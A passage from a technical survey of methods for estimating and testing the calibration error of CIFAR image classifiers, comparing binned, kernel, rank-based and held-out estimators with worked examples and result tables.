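Roelofs and colleagues support the assumption with a result from signal detection theory, under which a classifier trained by maximum likelihood on unlimited data should have a rising accuracy curve. They also point out that common recalibration methods make the same assumption. Neither argument guarantees that a particular network's curve will rise.

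If true accuracy falls as confidence rises over some range, the sweep can miss a large error. Suppose a classifier is right about all 450 images that it gives a confidence of 0.52 and wrong about all 550 that it gives 0.58. Two equal-mass bins have accuracies of 0.9 and 0, so the sweep goes back to one bin and gives an ECE of 0.103, while the true ECE is 0.535.

The sweep can also stop early when the assumption holds, because measured accuracy can drop from one bin to the next by chance. This is likely on CIFAR-10, where most equal-mass bins have confidence close to 1 and nearly the same true accuracy.

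Roelofs and colleagues compared the sweep with the debiased estimator in simulations based on real networks. Both methods used equal-mass bins, and the debiased estimator used 15 of them. The mean absolute bias was 0.347 for the sweep and 0.504 for the debiased estimator. These must be percentage points, since the simulated errors were mostly below 20%. The sweep's advantage was largest with small test sets, and its estimates also varied less.

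For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the debiased estimator instead had significantly less bias than the sweep, perhaps partly because the sweep chose the number of bins poorly in this case.

The comparison favours the sweep partly because every accuracy curve in the simulations rises by construction. Most of the simulated networks were also far from calibrated. A recalibrated network is closer to perfect calibration, so there is more reason to use the debiased estimator on it. Roelofs and colleagues say that choosing between the two is "splitting hairs", since both improve on ordinary equal-width bins.

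### Choosing the number of bins by cross-validation

Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins as one would choose the complexity of any fitted model. They prove that binned ECE is the average distance between the diagonal and a function fitted to the test labels. Within each bin, the function is a line with slope 1 and a height fitted by least squares.

They therefore divide the test set into ten parts. For each number of bins, they fit the function on nine parts and measure its squared error on the remaining one, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They choose the number of bins with the lowest average error, but prefer fewer bins if the difference in error is below 0.1%.

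They needed a nearly exact accuracy curve to compare methods, so they used CIFAR-5m, a collection of over five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained three networks, recalibrated each with six methods, and estimated the true curves from a million other images. The table gives the average errors for top-label calibration on test sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images. All three methods in the table use equal-mass bins and the correction for absolute gaps.

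| Number of bins | Error of the reliability diagram | Error of the ECE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 1.42 points | 0.45 points |
| Monotonic sweep | 1.10 points | 0.51 points |
| Cross-validation | 1.24 points | 0.64 points |

The sweep gave the best diagrams, but 15 bins gave the best estimates of ECE. A diagram's errors at different confidence levels can cancel when ECE averages the gaps, so a worse diagram can still give a better estimate. Cross-validation chooses the bins that best predict the labels, which may not be the bins that best estimate ECE. The preference for fewer bins also improved most of the diagrams but made the ECE estimates worse overall.

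Cross-validation did better with more data. With 10,000 images, its diagrams had an average error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.66 for 15 bins and 0.68 for the sweep. These averages also include three tasks that each separate one class from the rest. For a single ECE figure on CIFAR, the results favour a fixed 15 equal-mass bins with the correction, while cross-validation is more useful for drawing the diagram.

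### Why an ordinary bootstrap interval can mislead

An estimate from 10,000 images needs an error bar, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. It draws 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, recomputes ECE, and repeats this many times. A 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting ECE values. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses such intervals, with 2,000 resamples and ten equal-width bins.

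The interval is biased upward even more than binned ECE. If a calibrated bin happens to have a gap of 0.03 in the test set, the resampled gaps centre on 0.03 instead of zero, and resampling adds new noise of about the same size. For the perfectly calibrated classifier similar to CIFAR-10, binned ECE averages 0.41%, but the resampled values average about 0.58%. Nearly all of them are above zero, so the interval misses the true ECE of zero.

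Using the debiased squared error in each resample does not solve the problem, because the correction removes only the noise from resampling. The results still centre on the uncorrected error of the original test set.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) instead reports binned ECE plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which it computes from the variance within each bin. This interval is centred on the biased estimate, so it has the same problem near zero. Both intervals are more reliable for a badly overconfident network, where the bias is small. The bootstrap is also more reliable for the difference in ECE between two similar classifiers on the same images, because much of the bias cancels.

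### A confidence interval for the L2 error

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval that accounts for the different behaviour of calibrated and miscalibrated classifiers. The difference comes from the terms $-2g\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ in the squared gap. If the classifier is miscalibrated, $-2g\varepsilon$ dominates, and the estimate's variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, $g$ is zero and only $\varepsilon^2$ remains. With a fixed number of bins, the variation then shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$, so a single formula for the standard error cannot cover both cases.

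For top-label calibration, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the confidences into equal-width bins and compute a debiased estimate $T$ of the squared error, leaving out bins with fewer than two images. Replace $T$ with zero if it is negative.
2. Estimate the standard error of $T$ for a miscalibrated classifier from the gaps and variances in the bins.
3. Form an interval around $T$, with an adjusted lower end that cannot go below zero.
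4. Include zero in the interval only if $T$ is small enough to be plausible for a perfectly calibrated classifier.
5. Take the square roots of both ends to get an interval for the $L_2$ error.

The debiased estimate matches that of Kumar and colleagues when all confidences in a bin are equal. When the confidences differ, it is slightly more accurate because it subtracts the variance of the individual differences between outcome and confidence.

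For bins of width $w$, step 4 includes zero if

$$T < \frac{z_\alpha \sigma_0}{n\sqrt{w}}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = 2\int_{1/K}^{1} p^2(1-p)^2\,dp.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for a 90% interval, and $\sigma_0$ is about 0.26 for both CIFAR datasets. With 10,000 images and bins of width 0.02, the interval therefore includes zero if the estimated $L_2$ error is below about 1.5%.

The guarantee holds for large test sets and requires a smooth accuracy curve. The number of bins must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, so that cancellation becomes negligible, but slowly enough for every bin to fill up. If the bins are too wide, the interval covers a binned error instead of the true one. CIFAR-10 fits the last requirement poorly because its lowest-confidence bins are almost empty.

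In simulations with only 100 data points, the 90% confidence intervals of Sun and colleagues contained the true calibration error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the error was small. Two other general methods were valid but gave wider intervals.

### Intervals for two CIFAR-100 networks

Sun and colleagues computed 90% intervals for a 40-layer DenseNet and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with bins of width 0.02. Two of the treatments, focal loss and MMCE, change how the network is trained instead of adjusting it afterwards. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, and MMCE adds a penalty for miscalibration.

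| Treatment | ResNet-110: $L_2$ error | 90% interval | DenseNet-40: $L_2$ error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.28% | 19.46–21.07% | 20.35% | 19.55–21.13% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.84% | 4.92–6.64% | 5.20% | 4.26–5.99% |
| Matrix scaling | 38.00% | 37.19–38.81% | 38.33% | 37.52–39.12% |
| Focal loss | 6.18% | 5.27–6.97% | 7.66% | 6.80–8.43% |
| MMCE | 5.53% | 4.60–6.32% | 5.58% | 4.63–6.38% |

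None of the intervals includes zero, so all ten networks are detectably miscalibrated, even after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling made both networks much worse.

For the DenseNet, the intervals for temperature scaling and focal loss do not overlap, and Sun and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is significantly better. For the ResNet, the intervals for temperature scaling, focal loss and MMCE all overlap, so the differences of up to 0.65 points between these methods are weak evidence for ranking them. An interval for the difference between two methods would be a more sensitive test, because all the methods use the same test images. The intervals reflect only the choice of test images, and training the same network again could change the error by more.

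The type of interval can matter a lot. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimate an $L_2$ error of 4.52%. The bootstrap interval runs from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs runs from 0 to 8.27%. Their interval is compatible with perfect calibration but also with a serious error, so they go too far in saying that it suggests the opposite conclusion.

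### Testing whether a classifier is calibrated

A hypothesis test checks only whether the observed error is too large for a calibrated classifier. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) bases its test on a debiased estimate of the squared $L_2$ error. For top-label calibration, the threshold comes from a simulation that marks each test prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, computes the estimate, and repeats this 1,000 times. The test rejects calibration if the estimate from the real labels is above the 95th percentile of the simulated estimates, which gives a 5% risk of a false alarm.

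A test can need debiasing even though its simulated threshold already includes the noise, because the noise depends on accuracy and can differ between a calibrated and a miscalibrated classifier. Suppose every bin holds five images with a confidence of 0.8. If the classifier is calibrated, the uncorrected squared gap averages $0.16/5 = 0.032$. If its true accuracy is 0.9, the average is $0.01 + 0.09/5 = 0.028$, so the miscalibrated classifier looks better calibrated. The debiased averages are 0 and 0.01, which are in the right order. *T-Cal* proves that the uncorrected statistic can fail in this way with the number of bins that is optimal for the debiased statistic.

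Sun and colleagues found in two-class simulations that checking whether their confidence interval contains zero detects miscalibration about as well as T-Cal. Their check is faster because it gets its threshold from a formula.

T-Cal can also test the full list of probabilities, but the number of bins soon becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. It divides each dimension into $n^{2/(4s+K-1)}$ parts, rounded down, where $n$ is the number of images, $K$ is the number of classes and $s$ describes the smoothness of the accuracy curve. Top-label calibration is treated as a two-class problem, so it needs 39 bins with 10,000 images and $s = 1$. Under the same conditions, the full list of ten CIFAR-10 probabilities has nine free dimensions with four divisions each, which makes 262,144 bins, or about 26 for every test image.

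## Estimating calibration error without bins

Bin boundaries are arbitrary. With ten equal-width bins, an image with confidence 0.899 shares a bin with one at 0.801 but not with one at 0.901. Three kinds of estimator avoid such boundaries. Kernel methods compare each image with all the others and give more weight to those with similar confidence. Ranking methods sort the images by confidence and compare each one only with its neighbours. Held-out recalibration fits a correction to part of the test set and measures how well it works on the rest.

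None of these bin-free estimators avoids the impossibility result for continuous confidences. Each one assumes something about the accuracy curve, measures something other than the population ECE, or gives only a lower bound.

### Kernel estimates of accuracy

A kernel estimate of the accuracy at an image's confidence $\hat{p}_j$ is a weighted average of the outcomes for all the other test images:

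$$\hat{a}(\hat{p}_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(\hat{p}_j; \hat{p}_i)\, Z_i}{\sum_{i \ne j} k(\hat{p}_j; \hat{p}_i)}.$$

The kernel $k$ is larger when the two confidences are closer. The average of $|\hat{a}(\hat{p}_j) - \hat{p}_j|$ over the test images estimates ECE, and the average of the squares estimates the squared $L_2$ error. A kernel that equals 1 for images in the same bin and 0 otherwise gives ordinary binning.

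*A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) uses a Beta kernel, which covers only the range from 0 to 1, where confidences lie. Its bandwidth $h$ controls how widely it averages over nearby confidences. With $h = 0.01$ and a target confidence of 0.90, images at 0.85 and 0.95 count about a quarter as much as an image at 0.90, and an image at 0.80 counts less than 1% as much. The kernel's typical width is $\sqrt{h\,p(1-p)}$, which is 0.03 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. The narrower width near 1 suits CIFAR-10, where most confidences are close to 1.

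Zhang, Kailkhura and Han had already used kernels in 2020, in a method called Mix-n-Match. By Bayes' theorem, the accuracy at confidence $p$ is the overall accuracy times the density of $p$ among correct predictions, divided by its density among all predictions. They estimated both densities with kernels, then computed the calibration error by numerical integration. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid the integration by averaging over the test images.

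The bandwidth involves the same tradeoff as the width of a bin: if it is too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, and if it is too narrow, the estimate is noisy. Popordanoska and colleagues leave out each image in turn and choose the bandwidth that best predicts its confidence from the confidences of the other images. This criterion doesn't take into account whether the predicted labels are correct, so the resulting bandwidth may suit the distribution of confidence but not the accuracy curve.

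The kernel estimate provably converges to the true error if the density of the predictions is Lipschitz continuous. Its error rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ applies to a fixed bandwidth, at which some calibration errors still cancel out however many images there are. The computation compares every pair of images, so 10,000 test images require about 100 million kernel values. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, extend the approach to the calibration part of any proper score, including log loss.

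The 2022 method was designed mainly to measure canonical calibration. By its estimates, temperature scaling worsened the canonical calibration of all four CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. For a ResNet-110, the estimated $L_1$ error rose from 0.133 to 0.170. This is weak evidence, because in a later benchmark by Berta and colleagues the same estimator was too high in at least 98% of the tests with more than two classes, typically by a factor of more than two. Temperature scaling also spreads the predictions out, which could increase the noise.

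### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's Smooth ECE also uses a kernel, but it smooths the residuals instead of estimating accuracy. A residual is the outcome minus the confidence, so at a confidence of 0.8 it is 0.2 for a correct label and −0.8 for a wrong one. The calculation spreads each residual over nearby confidences with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, folding back any part that would fall below 0 or above 1. It then adds up the curves and measures the area between the result and zero:

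$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t - \hat{p}_i)\,(Z_i - \hat{p}_i) \right| dt.$$

Where the classifier is calibrated, positive and negative residuals cancel, apart from noise. Widening the bell curve never reduces this cancellation, so the area shrinks or stays the same as $\sigma$ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the $\sigma$ at which the area equals $\sigma$, and report that value. Bisection can find it because the area is larger than $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is small and smaller than $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is large.

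This choice makes sense if the aim is to measure distance from calibration, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines as the average absolute change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. Smoothing with width $\sigma$ roughly ignores changes of size $\sigma$ in the confidences, and the area that remains is the error that such changes cannot remove. Setting $\sigma$ equal to this area keeps the error removed by smoothing from exceeding the error reported.

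A classifier's distance from calibration can be much smaller than its ECE. Suppose half the images have a confidence of 0.49 and a correct label, and the other half have a confidence of 0.51 and a wrong label. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.51 in both halves, so the population ECE is 0.51. But changing every confidence to 0.50 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. Changing each confidence by 0.01 can therefore take ECE from 0 to 0.51. *A Unifying Theory* objects to ECE because of this discontinuity.

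With unlimited data, Smooth ECE is about 0.064 for this classifier, which differs from both the distance and the ECE. *A Unifying Theory* calls a measure "consistent" if it can be bounded above and below by powers of the distance. Smooth ECE is consistent, but it can be on the order of the square root of the distance, which is 0.1 when the distance is 0.01. The paper proves that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can guarantee a tighter relationship to the distance than this quadratic one.

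Calculating the distance itself is harder, because the nearest calibrated classifier could use information in the images that the confidence leaves out. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that exact calculation is NP-hard in general. It also proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is extremely large for photographs.

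The same kernel smoothing produces reliability diagrams without bins. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 instead of choosing it automatically. On CIFAR-10, that bandwidth would blur together most of the predictions between 0.95 and 1. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the diagrams because they do not show how well confidence separates right from wrong labels, which made it harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression.

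### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE, which has no bandwidth or number of bins to choose. It sorts the test images by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one, adds up the products and divides by $n$:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (Z_{(i)} - \hat{p}_{(i)})(Z_{(i+1)} - \hat{p}_{(i+1)}).$$

The subscript $(i)$ refers to the image with the $i$-th lowest confidence. Despite its name, rankECE estimates the squared $L_2$ error. If two images have the same confidence and independent outcomes, the average product of their residuals equals the product of their average residuals, which is the squared gap.

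Suppose both have a confidence of 0.8 and the true accuracy is 0.6. Both labels are correct with probability 0.36, exactly one is correct with probability 0.48, and both are wrong with probability 0.16. The average product is

$$0.36 \times 0.04 - 0.48 \times 0.16 + 0.16 \times 0.64 = 0.04,$$

the square of the true gap of 0.2. Squaring a single residual would instead give an average of 0.28, because it would include the noise in the outcome.

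Neighbours in a real test set have slightly different confidences, so the match is only approximate. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average of rankECE over test sets is between zero and the true squared error. With at least four images, this average is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, whereas the binned population error can be zero even for a miscalibrated classifier.

They also prove that rankECE stays close to its own average whatever the accuracy curve looks like. No estimator can have such a guarantee for the population ECE or $L_2$ error. But the guarantee is too loose to be very useful at the size of a CIFAR test set. With 10,000 images, it puts rankECE within 0.031 of its average with 95% probability, while an $L_2$ error of 10% is only 0.01 on this squared scale.

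The rankECE estimator is better than binning at detecting rapid changes in the gap between confidence and accuracy. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the gap flips between 0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, which gives a squared calibration error of 0.04. An estimate with ten bins would be at most 0.016, even with unlimited data. With 10,000 images, rankECE averages at least 0.0379.

RankECE is noisier than binned estimators. For the perfectly calibrated CIFAR-10-like classifier, its standard deviation is about 0.00065. Chatterjee and Barber's large-sample test, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would therefore reject calibration only if the estimated $L_2$ error exceeded about 3.3%. With the debiased estimator and ten equal-width bins, the threshold would be about 1.3%. Bins average away much more noise, and a trained network's accuracy is unlikely to change as abruptly as in the example.

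In simulations and on four models that classify product reviews, rankECE was closer to the reference value than the binned squared error was. But the binned estimates had no noise correction, and for the review models the reference value was a debiased binned estimate. The experiments therefore do not show that rankECE is more accurate than debiased binned estimates.

### Testing a correction on held-out images

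V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, estimates the $L_1$ error by checking whether a fitted correction predicts the direction of the gap on new images. For top-label calibration, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. On four parts, fit a recalibration function $\hat{a}(p)$, which estimates the accuracy at each confidence.
3. For each image $i$ in the fifth part, set $s_i = 1$ if the function raises the confidence, $s_i = -1$ if it lowers it and $s_i = 0$ if it leaves it unchanged.
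4. Multiply each residual by its sign to get $s_i(Z_i - \hat{p}_i)$.
5. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one, then average over all images. Report zero if the average is negative.

The products can be understood as bets on a ticket that pays 1 if the label is correct and whose price is the classifier's confidence. A gambler buys the ticket if the correction suggests that the confidence is too low and sells it if the correction suggests that it is too high. V-ECE is the gambler's average profit. If the classifier is calibrated, every price is fair, so no strategy makes a profit on average.

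The same reasoning gives the proof that V-ECE is a lower bound. At confidence $p$, the outcome averages $a(p)$, and the fitted sign $s(p)$ does not depend on the held-out label. The expected product is therefore

$$s(p)\,(a(p) - p) \le |a(p) - p|.$$

Averaging over images gives the expected estimate on the left and the population ECE on the right. The two are equal if the sign is right wherever there is a gap. A wrong sign at confidence $p$ lowers the contribution at $p$ by twice the gap, because it subtracts the gap instead of adding it.

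The proof fails if the correction was fitted using the label. A function flexible enough to fit every outcome would raise the confidence for each correct prediction and lower it for each wrong one, so every product would be positive. The estimate would then equal binned ECE with one image per bin.

V-ECE uses only the sign of the correction, so an inaccurate correction can still give the right estimate. Suppose the confidence is 0.90, the true accuracy is 0.88 and the fitted function gives 0.85. V-ECE still recovers the gap of 0.02 on average. Measuring the improvement in the Brier score, the standard way to estimate the squared error by recalibration, would give $0.02^2 - 0.03^2 = -0.0005$, because the corrected value is further from the true accuracy than the original confidence.

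Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out images. For simplicity, the observed accuracy in each group is also the true accuracy.

| Images | Confidence | Correct labels | Fitted accuracy | Sign | Sum of residuals | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 66 | 0.63 | + | 66 − 60 = 6 | 6 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 225 | 0.70 | − | 225 − 240 = −15 | 15 |
| 600 | 0.95 | 564 | 0.96 | + | 564 − 570 = −6 | −6 |

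The contributions add up to 15, so the estimate is 0.015. The true error is $(6 + 15 + 6)/1{,}000 = 0.027$. The fitted accuracy of 0.70 is too low for the second group, where the true accuracy is 0.75, but this doesn't affect the estimate. The small mistake in the third group lowers the estimate by 0.012 because it produces the wrong sign.

As with the debiased binned estimator, reporting zero for negative averages adds a slight upward bias, which weakens the lower bound a little.

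### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

V-ECE can also be split into an overconfidence estimate and an underconfidence estimate, which add up to the total. The first is the sum of $\hat{p}_i - Z_i$ over images whose confidence the correction lowers, and the second is the sum of $Z_i - \hat{p}_i$ over images whose confidence it raises, each divided by the total number of images.

In the example, the estimated overconfidence is 0.015 (true value 0.021) and the estimated underconfidence is zero (true value 0.006). On average, each estimate is no larger than the true value, so an estimate of zero does not rule out underconfidence.

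The formula of Berta and colleagues defines overconfidence relative to the more likely of two outcomes. When a CIFAR-100 network has a confidence of 0.3 in its top label, the more likely outcome is that the label is wrong, so their formula would swap overconfidence and underconfidence. The version above avoids this by always defining both relative to the top label.

### The V-ECE benchmark

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE and other estimators on their 176 binary classifiers with known calibration errors. The classifiers came from 22 datasets in the CalArena collection, and each had three sets of artificial labels. The table gives the results for the $L_1$ error from the paper's appendix. Total error is the sum of the estimation errors as a percentage of the sum of the true calibration errors.

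| Estimator | Total error | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE with beta calibration | 22% | 0.84 | 24% |
| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Equal-mass ECE, 15 bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| Equal-width ECE, 15 bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimate | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

The default version of V-ECE fits a temperature and then adjusts the result with many small decision trees, which takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 examples. Beta calibration fits a curve with only three parameters and takes a few milliseconds for the same number. It does as well as the default on the $L_1$ error, as expected if only the sign matters.

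The clearest result is the direction of the errors, with the versions of V-ECE too high in only 13% to 34% of the tests, according to the paper's main text, compared with 69% to 98% for most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data. Smooth ECE is a special case because it is not designed to estimate the $L_1$ error. With unlimited data it could never exceed that error, so any values above it here must come from noise.

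It is less clear how much more accurate V-ECE is than binning, because the main text and the appendix table disagree. For the $L_1$ error, the main text reports that equal-mass ECE was statistically tied with default V-ECE, but the table marks default V-ECE as significantly more accurate. The range for overestimates by V-ECE is 13% to 34% in the main text and 6% to 27% in the table. For the squared error, the main text reports that default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the debiased binned estimator, but the table shows no significant difference.

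Equal-mass ECE usually overestimates the true calibration error and V-ECE usually underestimates it, so reporting both gives a rough range. This range is not a confidence interval, because noise can raise V-ECE above the true error and cancellation within bins can lower binned ECE below it.

The benchmark uses only tabular data, so it does not test whether the results carry over to CIFAR. The estimators worked with the probability of one fixed class, which can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas CIFAR-10 confidences are mostly close to 1. On CIFAR-10, a fitted correction has to get the sign of very small gaps right. Each mistake has little effect, but mistakes could affect most of the test set.

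### A comparison on CIFAR networks

*Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (Gruber and Bach, 2024) compares estimators on real CIFAR networks, whose true calibration error is unknown. Its method relies on the same fact as rankECE but uses all pairs of images. For two different images, the expected product of their residuals equals the product of the gaps at their two confidences. An estimator that predicts the gap at every confidence therefore also predicts these products, so estimators can be compared by their mean squared error on held-out pairs.

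The experiment used 80% of each test set to fit and tune the estimators by cross-validation and the remaining 20% to compute the final calibration error. The five networks for each dataset were a LeNet, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and two ResNet-110s, one of which was trained with randomly skipped layers. The table shows the root mean squared error, multiplied by 100, for three of the networks. Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth function to the products of residuals, and the version in the table fits the residuals first.

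| Network | 15 bins | Tuned number of bins | Kernel density estimate | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.14 | 6.12 | 13.7 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5.40 | 5.39 | 7.46 | 5.38 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.66 | 20.43 | 23.74 | 20.51 |

Most of the resulting top-label $L_2$ estimates on CIFAR-10 roughly agreed, but the kernel density estimate of Popordanoska and colleagues was an outlier for the DenseNet, the Wide ResNet and the ResNet with skipped layers. Its score of 13.7 for the DenseNet implies typical predicted gaps of about 34 percentage points, which is implausible for this network.

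The scores cannot separate the other methods because the products consist mostly of noise. An estimator that predicted a gap of zero everywhere would score 100 times the top-label Brier score. For a network with a score near 6.1 and a true $L_2$ error of 7%, a perfect estimator would score only about 0.02 lower than that, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.12 for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Gruber and Bach acknowledge that their measure may not be sensitive enough to rank the estimators.

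The agreement between the estimates is better evidence that 15 bins are adequate for these networks, although methods that agree can share the same error. Gruber and Bach did not recalibrate the networks. Without recalibration, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are large compared with the noise, so the choice of estimator matters least.

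## Calibration results across architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The best-known comparison of architectures is from 2017. Guo and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset, fitted a temperature on the 5,000 validation images, and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins on the 10,000 test images. The networks are old, but researchers still compare new results with their ECE values. "SD" stands for stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips layers.

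| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ECE before scaling | ECE after | CIFAR-100 error | ECE before scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-110 (SD) | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.60% | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.33% | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
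| LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |

Before temperature scaling, LeNet has the highest error and the lowest ECE on both datasets. After scaling, it has the highest ECE on CIFAR-10 and the second highest on CIFAR-100. Its ECE is lowest before scaling because it is less overconfident on average, and a single temperature can correct the other networks' average overconfidence.

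### Which differences are larger than noise?

A different sample of 10,000 test images would typically change the unscaled values by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110 and the Wide ResNet are therefore tied on CIFAR-10, at 4.60% and 4.52%, while DenseNet's 3.28% is clearly lower. On CIFAR-100, the differences between DenseNet, LeNet and the other three networks are far too large to be due to chance.

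The scaled values are much closer to the noise floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would show on average. With 15 bins, the floor is about 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100 at the accuracy of the four deeper networks, and about 0.8% and 1.2% at LeNet's accuracy. These rough estimates assume that 98% of the predictions in the top bin are correct and that the predictions outside it are spread evenly over the 12 bins between 0.13 and 0.93. A perfectly calibrated network's ECE would vary around the floor with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

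On CIFAR-10, only ResNet-110 is well above its floor, by about three standard deviations. The order of the other four networks could easily be due to chance, and DenseNet's 0.33% is lower than a perfectly calibrated network would usually score. On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet and LeNet have more error than noise can explain, but the data do not support any ranking of the two ResNet-110s and DenseNet. Each row describes a single trained network, so even a clear difference between two architectures might not reappear if someone retrained both.

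### How the error rate limits ECE

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy} = \text{error rate}.$$

An overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and it reaches that limit when the network reports a confidence of 1 for every image. An overconfident network with 6% error on CIFAR-10 therefore can't have an ECE above 6%, while one with 28% error on CIFAR-100 can have an ECE of up to 28%.

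A network's average confidence also implies a number of mistakes. If ResNet-110 is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on CIFAR-10 is 98.39%, which implies 161 mistakes on 10,000 images. It made 621. The same calculation for LeNet and for CIFAR-100 gives:

| Network and dataset | ECE before scaling | ECE as a share of error | Implied mistakes | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
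| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 74% | 161 | 621 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 59% | 1,130 | 2,783 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 3.02% | 19% | 1,255 | 1,557 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 11% | 4,007 | 4,492 |

ResNet-110's ECE is 3.6 times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. But it makes 3.9 times as many mistakes as its confidence implies on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5 times as many on CIFAR-100. Someone who relies on the network's confidence to catch mistakes might reasonably consider the CIFAR-10 version worse.

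Guo and colleagues noticed the effect of accuracy on calibration with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where a ResNet had an ECE of only 0.44% and an error rate of 1.98%. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that their two CIFAR-10 classifiers were well calibrated "because their accuracy is so high". They then trained both with only 4,000 labelled images, which lowered accuracy to 78.0% and 74.9% and made differences in calibration easier to see.

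Raw ECE barely detects overconfidence when the error rate is very low. The largest vision transformer has an error of 0.50% on CIFAR-10. A network with the same error that assigned a confidence of 1 to every image would have an ECE of 0.50%. That is lower than ResNet-110's 0.83% after temperature scaling, even though the constant confidence would not help a user decide which labels to doubt.

The limit does not apply to underconfidence. A network that is right 99.5% of the time but always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 9.5%.

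### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

To find out why newer networks were more overconfident, Guo and colleagues varied one feature at a time:

- **Depth.** ECE rose substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer on CIFAR-100.
- **Width.** ECE also rose as they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals between layers during training, made a 6-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. This happened at both high and low learning rates.
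- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet. ECE kept falling well past the amount of weight decay that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues do not claim that these features cause miscalibration, and later results support only some of the pattern. In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) measured pretrained networks from public repositories, using 15 bins and 5,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers had ECEs of 11.21%, 13.95%, 14.99% and 14.72%. ECE rose with depth up to 44 layers, and the small drop at 56 layers is within the noise.

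Their results for width go the other way. ShuffleNetV2 is a compact convolutional network that comes in several widths:

| Width, relative to the standard version | CIFAR-100 error | ECE before scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.14% | 12.93% | 2.22% |
| 1.0 | 28.42% | 11.68% | 3.68% |
| 1.5 | 26.40% | 9.86% | 4.56% |
| 2.0 | 25.08% | 7.68% | 4.26% |

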